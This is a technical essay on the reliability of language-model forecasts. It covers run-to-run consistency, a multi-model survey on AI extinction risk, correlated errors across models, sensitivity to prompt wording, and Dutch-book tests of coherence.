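Averaging k runs of each model divides the variance within models by k and leaves the variance between them unchanged. The ICC of the averages is therefore higher, and the Spearman-Brown formula, which psychologists devised to predict how much more reliable a longer test would be, gives its value:

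ICC of the mean of k runs = k × ICC / (1 + (k − 1) × ICC)

### What 241 models said about extinction

Kauk took his extinction question word for word from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. On 6 November 2026, he sent it to models from 33 developers through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. Each model answered five times at each of its reasoning settings, from no reasoning to maximum effort. The models had no web access.

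| | Respondents | Median | Mean | Middle 90% of answers | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 241 | 10.0% | 10.2% | 3.5% to 15.8% | 4.6 points |
| AI researchers | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 0% to 70% | 23.0 points |

The models' figures are averages of five runs at the default setting. Averaging makes them look slightly more alike than single answers would, but this effect is far too small to explain the difference between the models and the researchers.

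More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates. For a typical model, the estimate rose from 7.0% at the lowest prices to 13.2% at the highest. Newer models did not give higher estimates than older ones, but they agreed more closely. Longer reasoning barely changed the estimate, though the top of the models' 90% intervals was 2.7 points higher at maximum effort than at medium.

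The ICC was 0.54 for a single run and 0.85 for the mean of five. Kauk used the formula to get the second figure, so recalculating it as (5 × 0.54) / (1 + 4 × 0.54) = 2.70 / 3.16 = 0.85 confirms the arithmetic but is not a separate measurement. By the same formula, an ICC of 0.90 would take eight runs.

These figures also give a rough size for the run-to-run variation in percentage points. The variance of the five-run averages is 4.6², or about 21. If 15% of that is left over from variation between runs, the variance of a single run is five times as large, about 16, and its standard deviation is 4 points. So a single answer typically lies about 4 points from its own model's average, on a question where the average is 10%. (The estimate is rough because the 4.6 covers only default settings, while the ICC covers all of them.)

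Some of those 4 points may not come from the models. Each prompt also asked for the most likely cause of the catastrophe, and Kauk shuffled the four options on every call, so the repeated prompts were not quite identical. OpenRouter used more than one hosting company for 60 of the models.

### What an ICC of 0.54 measures

Kauk's ICC measures whether differences between models, or between settings of one model, are repeatable. This matters for a finding such as the link between price and risk. The ICC is less useful for judging how consistent a single model is, because it also depends on how much the models differ from each other.

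In Kauk's data, the standard deviation was 5.5 points among models released before March 5, 2026, and 3.4 points among those released on or after that date. If a single run varied by 4 points in both groups, the ICC would be about 0.63 for the older models and 0.35 for the newer ones. The newer models would look much less reliable because they differ less from one another, even though each was just as steady. If all models gave the same answer apart from random variation, the ICC would be zero. For a single model, it is better to report the standard deviation between runs, in percentage points.

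The answers about causes were more consistent, but they were also more likely to match by chance. All runs named the same cause in 72% of the combinations of model and setting. At default settings, 88% of answers named loss of control over AI, so five answers drawn at random from these would all agree about 53% of the time.

Repeated runs of one prompt also don't show how much forecasts vary with the choice of prompt. Messing tested this on ratings of political ideology. Intervals meant to contain the right value 95% of the time did so only 49% of the time when calculated without accounting for the choice of prompt, temperature and judging model, and 93% of the time when calculated with those choices included. Averaging over several wordings can reduce some of this variation, but more runs of the same wording cannot. A model could also repeat 95% of its answers exactly and still contradict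 itself on related questions.

### Does agreement make a forecast more credible?

The 241 models put the risk of extinction at 10.2% on average, but it isn't credible that this figure is accurate to within 0.6 points. That margin comes from a standard error of 4.6/√241, or 0.3 points, which assumes that the models are independent and have no error in common, so that their errors cancel out.

Suppose each forecast is the right probability t plus an error s that all the models share and an error uᵢ that belongs to one model:

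forecastᵢ = t + s + uᵢ

If the individual errors are independent, average zero and have variance V, the expected squared error of the mean of k forecasts is

s² + V/k

More forecasts reduce the second term but not the first. If their training data led all the models to overstate the risk by eight points, the average of 241 models would still be about eight points too high. Disagreement among the models gives an estimate of V but not of s.

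One reason Kauk suspects that the models are repeating their training data is that 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. He allows that newer models may draw partly on some knowledge of their own abilities. Higher estimates from more capable models would fit that, but also other explanations, and price is an imperfect measure of capability. He suggests checking whether models still give similar estimates when developers leave published ones out of the training data. That would be a good test, because agreement is evidence only if the models would have answered differently had the risk been different, and models that repeat published figures would give 10% regardless.

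Researchers can measure shared error directly on questions with known answers. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) used 529 Fermi questions, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to work out exactly. They collected about 350 answers to each question from each of 15 open models. For the median model, 91% of the variance in error came from errors that all its answers to a question had in common. This share is also an ICC, but a high value is undesirable here because it means that repeating the question mostly reproduces the same mistake.

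The ICC, written ρ, determines how many independent answers N repeated answers are worth:

effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

With ρ at 0.906, thirty answers are as informative as 1.1 independent ones. Averaging thirty runs reduced the error by a median of only 1.7%, whereas without the shared error it would have fallen by 74% to 79%. When groups of five copies of a model revised their answers after seeing one another's, disagreement fell by 93%, but the shared error stayed almost the same. The figures concern quantities, not probabilities, and may not apply to the best current systems, because all the models were fairly small and ran without extended reasoning.

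### Averaging over different models

A second model helps only if it makes different mistakes. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 resolved Metaculus questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, so by the formula above the three models were equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. Spiro cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for members of human crowds.

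The models' faults probably overlap less than the 0.77 suggests. Spiro measured each model's error against the outcome, which was the same for all three. If an event with a true probability of 30% happens, every forecaster who correctly said 30% has an error of 70 points in the same direction, so even excellent forecasters would have correlated errors. Spiro's figures for average error are clearer evidence of a shared fault. All three models overestimated how often the answer would be "yes", by 12, 7 and 14 points, so the average of the three was also too high, by 11 points. These are old models, and some may have been trained on the answers to a number of the questions.

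Aitchison and colleagues tested newer models on 113 questions from a 2025 Metaculus tournament. They tried every combination of five forecasts per question from five models, using no model more than three times. The best combination took two forecasts from a model trained specifically for forecasting and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model on its own, but leaving it out lowered the score the most, by about 1.7 points on a scale where answering 50% to everything scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Leaving out either GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the score by less than 0.1 points, because their forecasts were so similar. The test had only 113 questions and no confidence intervals, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the exact numbers. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) gives a more extreme example from disease forecasting, in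 which averaging 28 models improved accuracy by 34%, when the theoretical improvement would have been 97% if their errors had been independent and unbiased.

An identity that Aitchison and colleagues take from earlier work on neural networks gives the exact gain from averaging. If p̄ is the mean of several forecasts pᵢ and y is the outcome, then

(p̄ − y)² = average of (pᵢ − y)² − average of (pᵢ − p̄)²

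The left side is the squared error of the average forecast. The first term on the right is the average squared error of the individual forecasts, and the last term is how much they disagree. The last term does not contain the outcome, so anyone can calculate the gain from averaging before the outcome is known. For Kauk's models the gain is 0.046², or about 0.002 on the Brier scale, so averaging them would barely improve on choosing one at random. For the AI researchers it is 0.23², or about 0.053. The first term remains unknown until the outcome is known.

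### Bias, information and noise

*Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) gives a more detailed account of forecasting error. It uses the example of a forecaster estimating the probability that two tosses of a fair coin both land heads. With no other information, the right answer is 25%.

- Information is what the forecaster knows that bears on the outcome. Someone who sees the first toss will say 50% after heads and 0% after tails, so the forecasts vary, but they vary with the outcome.
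- Bias is a systematic tendency to go too high or too low. Someone who thinks the coin lands heads 60% of the time will say 36%.
- Noise is variation unrelated to the outcome. Someone who sees an unrelated toss and mistakes it for the first one will also say 50% or 0%, but the forecasts will be useless.

Estimating bias, information and noise requires known outcomes. Bias is the average gap between forecasts and outcomes, information is how closely forecasts follow outcomes, and noise is the remaining variation in the forecasts. Satopää and colleagues consider it difficult, and arguably impossible, to separate noise from bias in forecasts of a single event.

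Repeated runs can reveal part of the noise even when the outcome is unknown. If a model gives different answers to the same question, the differences can't be information about the outcome, because the outcome is the same for every run. But noise can also repeat from run to run. The forecaster who saw the wrong toss would give the same answer if asked again, and a language model might raise its forecast on every run because of an irrelevant news story. Low variation between runs therefore doesn't rule out a lot of noise.

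In *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (2021), the same researchers found that simple averaging works almost entirely by reducing noise, whereas prediction markets also reduce bias and make better use of information.

Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) applied the method to a language model in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*. They trained copies of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to forecast news events, rewarding each copy according to a different proper score. They then ran every copy five times on 965 new questions. The table compares the original model with the copies trained on the Brier and logarithmic scores. The last three columns show each component's estimated contribution to the improvement over the original, as a percentage of the original model's Brier score.

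| Model | Brier score, single runs | Brier score, median of five runs | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.186 | 0.179 | | | |
| Trained on the logarithmic score | 0.165 | 0.163 | 6.1% | 1.3% | 2.6% |
| Trained on the Brier score | 0.165 | 0.161 | 5.8% | 3.7% | 0.4% |

Taking the median of five runs improved the original model's Brier score by 0.007 but only reduced its expected calibration error from 0.110 to 0.107. Most of its miscalibration was common to all the runs. Training on outcomes cut the expected calibration error to 0.043 with the logarithmic score and 0.057 with the Brier score.

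The two trained models were equally accurate on single runs, but for different reasons. The one trained on the logarithmic score was less noisy, while the one trained on the Brier score had more information and improved more when the median of several runs was used. Turtel and colleagues suggest that a less noisy model may suit someone who acts on individual forecasts, and that noise matters less to someone who can combine several. When they repeated the training three times with each score, the small differences in accuracy changed between attempts, but the model trained on the logarithmic score remained less noisy.

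## How much does the wording of the prompt change the forecast?

Repeated runs of one prompt don't measure how much the forecast changes when users word the same question differently. One person asks whether a ceasefire will "hold" until June 1, another asks whether it will "last" until June 1, and each sees only one answer. Kauk's five runs all used the same wording of the extinction question, so we can't tell from them whether another wording would have produced 5% or 20%.

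### Which changes ought to matter

Whether a forecast should change when the prompt changes depends on what changed in the prompt. The table uses "Will the ceasefire hold until June 1?" as the original question.

| Change | Example | What should happen to the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "Will the ceasefire last until June 1?" | It stays the same |
| Output format | Answer as "1 in X" instead of a percentage | Same probability in other units |
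| Reversed question | "Will the ceasefire break down before June 1?" | 30% becomes 70% |
| Assigned role | "You are an experienced diplomat" | It may change |
| Reasoning instructions | "Start from how often ceasefires last" | It may change, ideally for the better |
| Added facts | A report of heavy shelling this morning | It falls |
| Changed resolution criteria | July 1 instead of June 1 | It falls or stays the same |

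Only paraphrasing the prompt, changing the output format, or reordering the evidence tests wording stability, because these changes keep both the meaning and the evidence the same. Reversing the question tests coherence, and adding facts tests sensitivity to evidence. Changing the resolution criteria creates a different question, though the two forecasts are still logically related. Giving the model a role or reasoning instructions keeps the question the same but tells the model to answer it differently, so users should expect the forecast to change somewhat.

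Rewording a question often changes several things at once. In the survey about extinction that titotal discusses, the follow-up asked for an answer as "1 in X" and also mentioned the odds of death by lightning. The median fell sharply, but the survey cannot show whether the new format or the added fact caused the drop.

Paraphrasing a question without changing its meaning is also harder than it looks. "Will the ceasefire still be in force on June 1?" can have a different answer from the original, even though the two seem equivalent. If the ceasefire collapses in April and the two sides restore it in May, the answer to the original is no, but the answer to this version is arguably yes. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) points out that different answers to two paraphrases are not evidence of failure if a reader could legitimately understand the paraphrases differently. The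 difference may even be useful, because it can reveal an ambiguity that the question writer missed.

Reversed questions avoid this problem, since the two probabilities should always add up to 1. *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (2026) calls this property complement consistency. It argues that because a user asks the two questions in separate conversations, the rules of probability alone do not force the answers to add up to 1. But if they don't, the number cannot be read as an opinion that the model holds independently of the wording.

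The forecast also depends on how researchers get the probability from the model. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) reports a test in which Qwen3.8-27B answered 480 pairs of questions. In each pair, one question was whether a label applied to an item, and the other was whether it did not. When the researchers read the probability from the first token of the answer, the two probabilities added up to 0.74 on average instead of 1, and the model in effect answered "no" to both questions in 196 pairs. When they asked the model to state a probability, the average sum was 1.05, and the more common mistake was answering "yes" to both, which happened in 47 pairs. A researcher who used only one of these methods would have drawn the wrong conclusion about whether the model tends to answer "yes" or "no".

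### Prompts meant to improve forecasts

Most experiments on forecasting prompts test whether different instructions improve the forecast. The largest, *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* by Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues, compared 37 prompts with a plain request for a percentage. It tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, all at a temperature of zero, on 100 ForecastBench questions that resolved in December 2024, after the models' training data ended. The table gives each prompt's estimated effect on the Brier score, where a negative number is an improvement.

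| Change in Brier score | Prompts |
|---|---|
| −0.014 to −0.011 | Frequency-based reasoning, base rate first, chain of thought, step-back |
| −0.009 to −0.005 | Pros and cons, premortem, question paraphrasing, time decomposition, hypothetical scenarios, echo, uncertainty quantification, explicit uncertainty sources, metacognition, deep breath, re-reading |
| −0.004 to +0.004 | Counterfactual reasoning, multiple reference classes, self-critique, simulated debate, analogical reasoning, superforecaster persona, structure, abstention, warning about overconfidence, warning about anchoring, emotional prompt, high personal stakes |
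| +0.006 to +0.011 | Tipping, scoring rule, event decomposition, few-shot examples, Fermi estimate, self-consistency, simulated dialogue, warning about round numbers |
| +0.030 to +0.033 | Bayesian reasoning, propose-evaluate-select |

Only the two prompts in the last row differed from the plain request by more than chance would explain, and both made the forecasts worse. A simpler analysis, which didn't account for the same questions and models recurring throughout the data, also found small improvements from three prompts: frequency-based reasoning, step-back, and base rate first, which told the model to start from the historical frequency of similar events.

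In a second experiment, Schoenegger and colleagues added the reasoning models o1 and o1-mini and tried 18 longer prompts, none of which reliably helped. Some combined the more promising prompts from the first experiment, and others came from OpenAI's and Anthropic's automatic prompt-writing tools or from earlier forecasting papers. One prompt, written by superforecasters, told the model to think of two or three related statements, give the odds of the event if each were true, and then settle on final odds. It raised the Brier score by 0.023.

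These losses are large for such weak forecasters. The four models in the first experiment had average Brier scores between 0.208 and 0.227, and answering 50% to every question scores 0.25. A penalty of 0.03 therefore removes most or all of their advantage over that baseline.

It isn't clear why the Bayesian prompt made forecasts worse. Its forecasts were 19.9 points from 50% on average, compared with 13.4 points for the plain request, and forecasts far from 50% score badly when a model has little information. But this can't be the whole explanation. Chain of thought, which asks the model to reason step by step, moved forecasts almost as far from 50% as propose-evaluate-select did (17.2 and 17.5 points), yet its estimated effect was a slight improvement.

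All of these models date from 2024, but work on newer ones suggests the same conclusion, at least for a related task. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) tests models including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.6. It compares its original prompt with two alternatives, one with instructions to consult a reference class of relevant literature and one with instructions to consider a mixture of scenarios. Neither alternative systematically improved accuracy across the models.

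### Small average effects can hide large shifts

In these results, the wording of the prompt hardly affects average accuracy. But a user with one question wants to know how much a different wording would have changed that one forecast, which average accuracy doesn't show.

The echo prompt is a good example because it only asks the model to repeat the question before answering. In the simpler analysis, it improved the Brier score by 0.011 on average, but the standard deviation of the change across individual forecasts was 0.097, about nine times as large. The size of the underlying shift follows from the definition of the score. If a forecast moves from p to p′ and the outcome is o, the squared error changes by

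(p′ − p) × (p′ + p − 2o)

For forecasts near 50%, the second factor is close to 1 or −1, so a shift of ten points raises or lowers the score by about 0.1. Most forecasts in the study were fairly close to 50%, so a standard deviation of 0.097 implies a typical shift of roughly ten points, although a few large shifts among many small ones would give the same figure. For the Bayesian prompt, the standard deviation was 0.172, which implies a typical shift of 17 or 18 points. Since the temperature was zero, random sampling can't account for much of these shifts.

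*FinForesight* (2026), a benchmark of financial forecasts for Chinese, American and Hong Kong markets, is one of the few studies that reword the forecasting question itself. It covers GPT-4.1-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, each combined with two research systems. Rewording the question, while keeping its meaning and the available evidence the same, materially changed 17% to 24% of the predictions. Small changes to the numbers in the prompt, such as their units or decimal precision, altered 7% to 9%. Yet the average score moved by less than 0.0026 in all four combinations.

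The steady average is weaker evidence that the models understand the task than *FinForesight* suggests. If rewording makes one prediction better and another worse by the same amount, the average does not change. The same problem affects *KairosAgent* (2026), which describes a system for forecasting series of measurements. Rewording the system's verbal descriptions of the data changed its mean squared error by at most 0.002, and the paper infers that the system responds to meaning rather than wording. That may be true, but average error cannot establish it. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) documents the same masking on other tasks, where adding nonsense words changes individual answers but leaves average accuracy roughly steady.

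### Is it the wording or chance?

Some of these shifts would have happened without any rewording. To measure wording stability, a researcher has to run each wording several times and check whether the gap between wordings is larger than the gaps between runs. If a single run has standard deviation σ, and the researcher averages k runs of each wording, then chance alone gives the difference between the two averages a standard deviation of

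σ × √(2/k)

*From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) reports σ for a recent system that breaks a question into factors, gives each factor a likelihood ratio (how much more probable that piece of evidence is if the event will happen than if it won't), and combines the ratios into a forecast. Over five runs on 50 Polymarket questions, the forecasts had an average standard deviation of 4.1 points with GPT-5.4. With one run of each wording, chance would therefore produce gaps of up to about 11 points in 95% of comparisons. With ten runs of each, that limit falls to under 4 points. The invented 15-point gap between the two banana questions would probably be an effect of the wording for this system, but it could easily be chance for a system with a standard deviation of 10 points.

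The same five runs also provide a natural test of rewording, because the system often described one factor in different words. With GPT-5.4, the likelihood ratios pointed in the same direction in 86% of groups of matching descriptions. In the other 14%, a factor counted in favour of the event under one description but not under another.

On questions with known answers, rewording a prompt usually changes whether a model is right more often than repeating the same prompt does. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) compares pairs of answers from the same model and counts how often one is right and the other wrong. This happened more often with different wordings than with the same wording in 11 of 12 settings. For Qwen-3 8B on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the rate was 6.6% for repeated samples of the same wording and 17.2% for different wordings.

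### Two calibrated wordings that disagree

A model can have a good calibration record even if rewording the prompt changes its forecasts a lot. Suppose a model forecasts whether governing parties will win elections, and their chances depend on whether they lead in the polls and whether the economy is growing. The elections are divided equally among the four combinations of these facts. Wording A leads the model to consider only the polls, and wording B leads it to consider only the economy.

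| Leads in polls | Economy growing | Party wins | Wording A | Wording B | Average of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 90% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Yes | No | 50% | 70% | 30% | 50% |
| No | Yes | 50% | 30% | 70% | 50% |
| No | No | 10% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| **Brier score** | | | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.19 |

Wording A is perfectly calibrated. It gives parties in the first two groups a 70% chance of winning, and on average they win 70% of the time. It gives parties in the other two groups a 30% chance, and on average they win 30% of the time. Wording B is also perfectly calibrated and has the same Brier score, so their records give no reason to prefer either one. But on half the elections their forecasts differ by 40 points, and both are wrong by 20 points.

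A study that reported only the change in average score would find that switching from A to B had no effect.

Averaging the forecasts from the two wordings lowers the Brier score to 0.19, because the average uses both facts. But the average is no longer calibrated. It is underconfident, since the party wins 90% of the time when the average is 70%, and 10% of the time when it is 30%.

Whenever two calibrated forecasters disagree, the average of their forecasts is not calibrated. If a forecaster is calibrated, the events given probability p have an average Brier score of p(1 − p), so the overall score is the base rate minus the mean of the squared forecasts. For wording A, that is 0.5 − 0.29 = 0.21. Averaging unequal forecasts always lowers the mean of their squares, here to 0.27, so a calibrated average would have to score 0.5 − 0.27 = 0.23, which is worse than either wording alone. But the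 score of an averaged forecast is never worse than the mean of the individual scores, so the average cannot be calibrated.

Someone with enough resolved elections could correct the average by replacing 70% with 90% and 30% with 10%, which would lower the Brier score to 0.17. Without outcomes, though, nobody could tell from the forecasts whether the average is too cautious, as it is here, or too bold. Suppose instead that neither fact has any bearing on the result and that parties win half the time in all four groups. The two wordings would give the same forecasts as before and disagree by the same amount, but each would now score 0.29 and their average 0.27. Averaging would still help by 0.02, but the right correction would be to move every forecast to 50%.

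### Steady confidence on questions with known answers

The most detailed studies of how prompt wording affects models use questions with known answers, and they measure a model's confidence in its own answer rather than the probability it assigns to a future event. They are therefore only indirect evidence about forecasts.

*Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) compared ten ways of measuring confidence on 11 language models and four sets of factual questions. It evaluated them on calibration and on three other tests that do not require knowing whether an answer is right.

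- Robustness is whether confidence stays the same when the instructions change but the model's answer does not. It equals 1 minus the average standard deviation of confidence across ten versions of the instructions, so 0.98 means that confidence typically varied by about two points.
- Stability is whether different phrasings of the same answer get the same confidence. The calculation is the same, applied to answers sampled from a single prompt.
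- Sensitivity is whether answers with different meanings get different confidence. It is the average gap in confidence between the commonest answer and the rarest, compared with the average gap among phrasings of the commonest answer.

A simulation shows the reason for the last measure, sensitivity. It used a confidence estimator based on each question's true difficulty but not on the answer given, so right and wrong answers to the same question received equal confidence. The estimator's calibration error was 0.01, its Brier score was 0.17 and its stability was a perfect 1.00, but its sensitivity was zero.

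Several real methods behaved much like this. The table shows results for one of the question sets, PopQA, averaged over all the models.

| Source of the confidence | Calibration error | Robustness | Stability | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention patterns inside the model | 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.05 |
| A classifier that reads the model's internal state before it answers | 0.08 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
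| Token probabilities of the answer | 0.39 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.20 |
| Probability of "True" when the model checks its answer | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.25 |
| Confidence stated by the model | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.07 |

The two best-calibrated methods in the table barely distinguished between different answers, and the two most sensitive ones were poorly calibrated. Stated confidence, which is the closest to what a user gets when asking for a forecast, hardly changed when the prompt was reworded but was very badly calibrated. Its robustness may also be overstated, because Xia and colleagues kept the questions the same and reworded only the instructions, for example from "answer the question" to "provide an answer to the question".

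For a forecaster, low sensitivity would mean giving much the same probability whatever the question or the news. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) notes that a constant output would look perfectly stable, and therefore tests relevant changes as well as irrelevant ones. Ordinary paraphrases had little effect there, and new evidence moved the probabilities in the expected direction. But the results were less stable when the evidence came before the definitions of the possible answers, although both versions contained the same information.

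Smaller models can be much more sensitive to the prompt. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee tested 15 open models with between one and eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and compared each model's best and worst accuracy across five versions of each prompt. On a test of whether film reviews are positive, the gap was 8 points for Phi-4-mini, 50 points for Mistral-7B and 92 points for a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. The larger models in this group were not consistently steadier. These gaps overstate the effect of rewording alone, because one version added three worked examples.

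The audit also found a scoring fault that looked like an effect of wording. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning on a set of science questions, the accuracy of five models fell by 72% to 88%. The scoring program read only the first character of each reply, so a reply that began with "Let" or "First" counted as wrong even if its final answer was right. Searching the same replies for the final answer recovered 94% of the loss. A paraphrase can also break the output in other ways. With one paraphrase, Mistral-7B almost never gave a confidence figure that the program could read on three of the five tests. Forecasting studies run the same risk, as GPT-5.2's results on Kalshi questions probably showed. Researchers should read some of the replies before treating a large shift as evidence about the model.

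### Averaging over wordings

If the choice of wording is arbitrary, a forecaster can use several wordings and average the forecasts. But averaging repeated runs of a single prompt also improves accuracy. On 1,610 ForecastBench questions, *AIA Forecaster* found that the mean of ten forecasts did substantially better than a single one chosen at random. To show that paraphrasing helps, a study therefore has to compare the average over several wordings with the average over the same number of runs of one prompt.

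In theory, it should help more. Suppose a user draws k wordings at random from all those that people might reasonably use and runs each one r times. The variance of the average forecast is then

V(wording)/k + V(run)/(k × r)

where V(wording) is the variance between the wordings' long-run averages and V(run) is the variance between runs of the same wording. Running the same wording more often reduces only the second term, whereas adding wordings reduces both. For illustration, let the standard deviation be 8 points between wordings and 4 points between runs. Twelve runs of one wording give an average with a standard deviation of 8.1 points, barely better than the 8.9 points of a single run. One run each of twelve wordings brings it down to 2.6 points. The user needs at least two runs of some wordings to tell the two sources of variation apart, but for the average itself, a new wording is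 always at least as good as another repeat.

In *Mapping from Meaning*, Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) made this comparison on factual questions. They sampled answers from a model and treated wide variation in meaning as a sign of uncertainty. They scored how well this measure separated right answers from wrong ones. A score of 50 is no better than chance, and 100 means every right answer ranked above every wrong one.

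| Model and question set | Twelve answers to one wording | Two answers to each of six wordings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, TriviaQA | 83.5 | 86.4 |
| GPT-3.5, Natural Questions | 69.2 | 72.0 |
| Llama 2 Chat, TriviaQA | 79.2 | 83.6 |
| Llama 2 Chat, Natural Questions | 68.1 | 73.1 |
| Llama 2 Base, TriviaQA | 87.5 | 88.1 |
| Llama 2 Base, Natural Questions | 77.8 | 77.9 |

For GPT-3.5, six answers, one to each of six wordings, did slightly better than twelve answers to one wording on both question sets. The gain almost disappeared for Llama 2 Base, which had not had the later training that turns a model into a chatbot. Cox and colleagues suggest that this training makes models more dependent on the exact wording. All three models are old, so the gains may differ for current ones.

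The study calls its score calibration, but the score measures discrimination, meaning it depends only on how the answers rank. If averaging made every probability too cautious, as in the election example, the ranking could still improve, and the score would show only that improvement. A user who needs accurate probabilities would still have to correct them using resolved questions, and the corrections that worked on Metaculus and Polymarket mostly made forecasts worse on Kalshi.

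The number of wordings needed depends on the model and the questions. *ReliableEval* (Lior, Habba and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to find it for benchmark scores. A researcher runs a cheap model on a large number of variants, such as 100, and treats the average score as the true value, then finds the smallest sample of variants whose average falls within one percentage point of it 90% of the time. The method needs known answers only because it averages accuracy, so the same procedure would work on forecasts. If forecasts had a standard deviation of 8 points between wordings, it would take about (1.64 × 8 / 3)², or 19, wordings to get an average within 3 points of the true one 90% of the time. Getting within one point, the margin Lior and colleagues use, would take about 170.

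All of this reduces only the errors that vary with the wording. A model that overestimates the risk of war in every wording will still overestimate it after 170 wordings, so the user also needs forecasters that make different mistakes. The user can get these by using different models or by giving each forecaster a different part of the evidence. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) cites evidence that the second method prevents forecasters from simply following one another.

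A more ambitious proposal is to sample systematically over wordings, models and perspectives, asking each model to answer as a domain expert, a sceptic, a political partisan and so on. The spread of answers would show which of these choices the forecast depends on. This is a sensible way to explore a question, and the cost is trivial for an important decision. But it is a doubtful way to arrive at a single number, because assigning a role does more than reword the question. A sceptic's forecast is expected to be lower or more cautious, so a model that gives such a number is following instructions. The average then depends on how many sceptics the user included. If seven of ten roles lean towards "no", the forecast will be low for reasons unrelated to the event.

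It is safer to average only over true paraphrases and to report other variations separately. The spread between paraphrases is also worth reporting, because ten wordings that all give 50% have the same average as ten that split evenly between 20% and 80%. In the second case, the user should first check that the wordings mean the same thing, then look at what each group of answers took into account.

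## How can forecasts be tested for contradictions before any outcome is known?

Suppose a model gives an event a 50% chance in one session and its negation a 60% chance in another. These probabilities add up to 110% instead of 100%. A reliability test would not detect this contradiction if each answer stayed the same across repeated runs and paraphrases.

If a model gives an event a 50% chance of happening and a 60% chance of not happening, treating those probabilities as prices gives a way to measure the contradiction. A ticket that pays $1 if the event happens costs 50 cents, and a ticket that pays $1 if it doesn't costs 60 cents. Someone who sells half of each ticket collects 25 + 30 = 55 cents. Exactly one ticket wins, so the seller pays out 50 cents whatever happens and keeps 5. A set of bets that wins in every case is traditionally called a Dutch book. Nobody can trade with a language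 model at its stated probabilities, so the profit is only a measure of the contradiction.

### De Finetti's theorem

In 1937 the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that a set of probabilities is coherent, meaning they can all come from a single distribution, exactly when no set of bets priced at those probabilities is guaranteed to win. Coherence rules out a guaranteed win because any set of bets at those prices has an average payoff of zero under that distribution, so it can't win in every case.

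The other half of the theorem says that if no Dutch book exists, at least one distribution would produce all the probabilities. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, argues that this half makes the theorem especially useful for testing models. A tester who works through a list of rules, such as the ten in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, can miss a contradiction that no rule covers. A search over all possible bets would find it, and if that search finds no guaranteed profit, the same answers will pass every other test of coherence.

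### The largest guaranteed profit

Andrews and Sarkar run this search on language models and report the largest profit that a bettor could guarantee per unit staked. They first divide the future into cases, each detailed enough to settle every question. An event and its negation need only two cases. Let pᵢ be the model's probability for event i, and let Mᵢⱼ be 1 if event i happens in case j and 0 if it doesn't. A bettor who stakes bᵢ on event i gains bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) in case j, and a negative stake is a bet against the event. The measure is

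guaranteed profit = max over stakes b of [ min over cases j of Σ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) ], with Σ|bᵢ| ≤ 1

The minimum is the bettor's result in the worst case, and the maximum is that result with the stakes that make it as good as possible. The stakes need a limit because doubling every bet would double the profit. Finding those stakes is a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that standard software solves quickly.

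The guaranteed profit equals the distance from the model's forecasts to the nearest coherent set, where distance means the largest change to any one forecast. In the example above, the nearest coherent pair is 45% and 55%, so each forecast has to change by 5 percentage points, which matches the profit of 0.05.

To see why the two are equal, take any coherent set of forecasts qᵢ. It comes from some distribution over the cases, and the bettor's average gain under that distribution is Σ bᵢ(qᵢ − pᵢ). Since the stakes total at most 1, this average can't exceed the largest gap between a qᵢ and its pᵢ. A profit guaranteed in every case can't exceed the average, so it can't exceed the distance to any coherent set, including the nearest one. The minimax theorem, a basic result in game theory, shows that the bettor can always find stakes that reach this limit.

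The guaranteed profit also sets a minimum for the model's error. Whatever the right probabilities are, they must be coherent, so they are at least as far from the model's forecasts as the nearest coherent set. A guaranteed profit of 0.05 means that at least one forecast is wrong by 5 points or more. For two answers to the same question, the profit is half the gap between them, so the answers of 20% and 35% to the banana question imply an error of at least 7.5 points.

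Andrews and Sarkar give an example from their own data, in which a model forecast the next day's return on a stock. It gave a 40.00% chance to a fall of up to one standard deviation and 38.33% to a rise of less than one standard deviation. In a separate session, it gave 81.67% to the return landing in either of these ranges. The first two add up to only 78.33%, so the bettor buys a ticket on each narrow range and sells a ticket on the wide one:

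| Return the next day | Bet on the fall | Bet on the rise | Bet against either | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small fall | +0.6000 | −0.3833 | −0.1833 | +0.0334 |
| Small rise | −0.4000 | +0.6167 | −0.1833 | +0.0334 |
| Anything larger | −0.4000 | −0.3833 | +0.8167 | +0.0334 |

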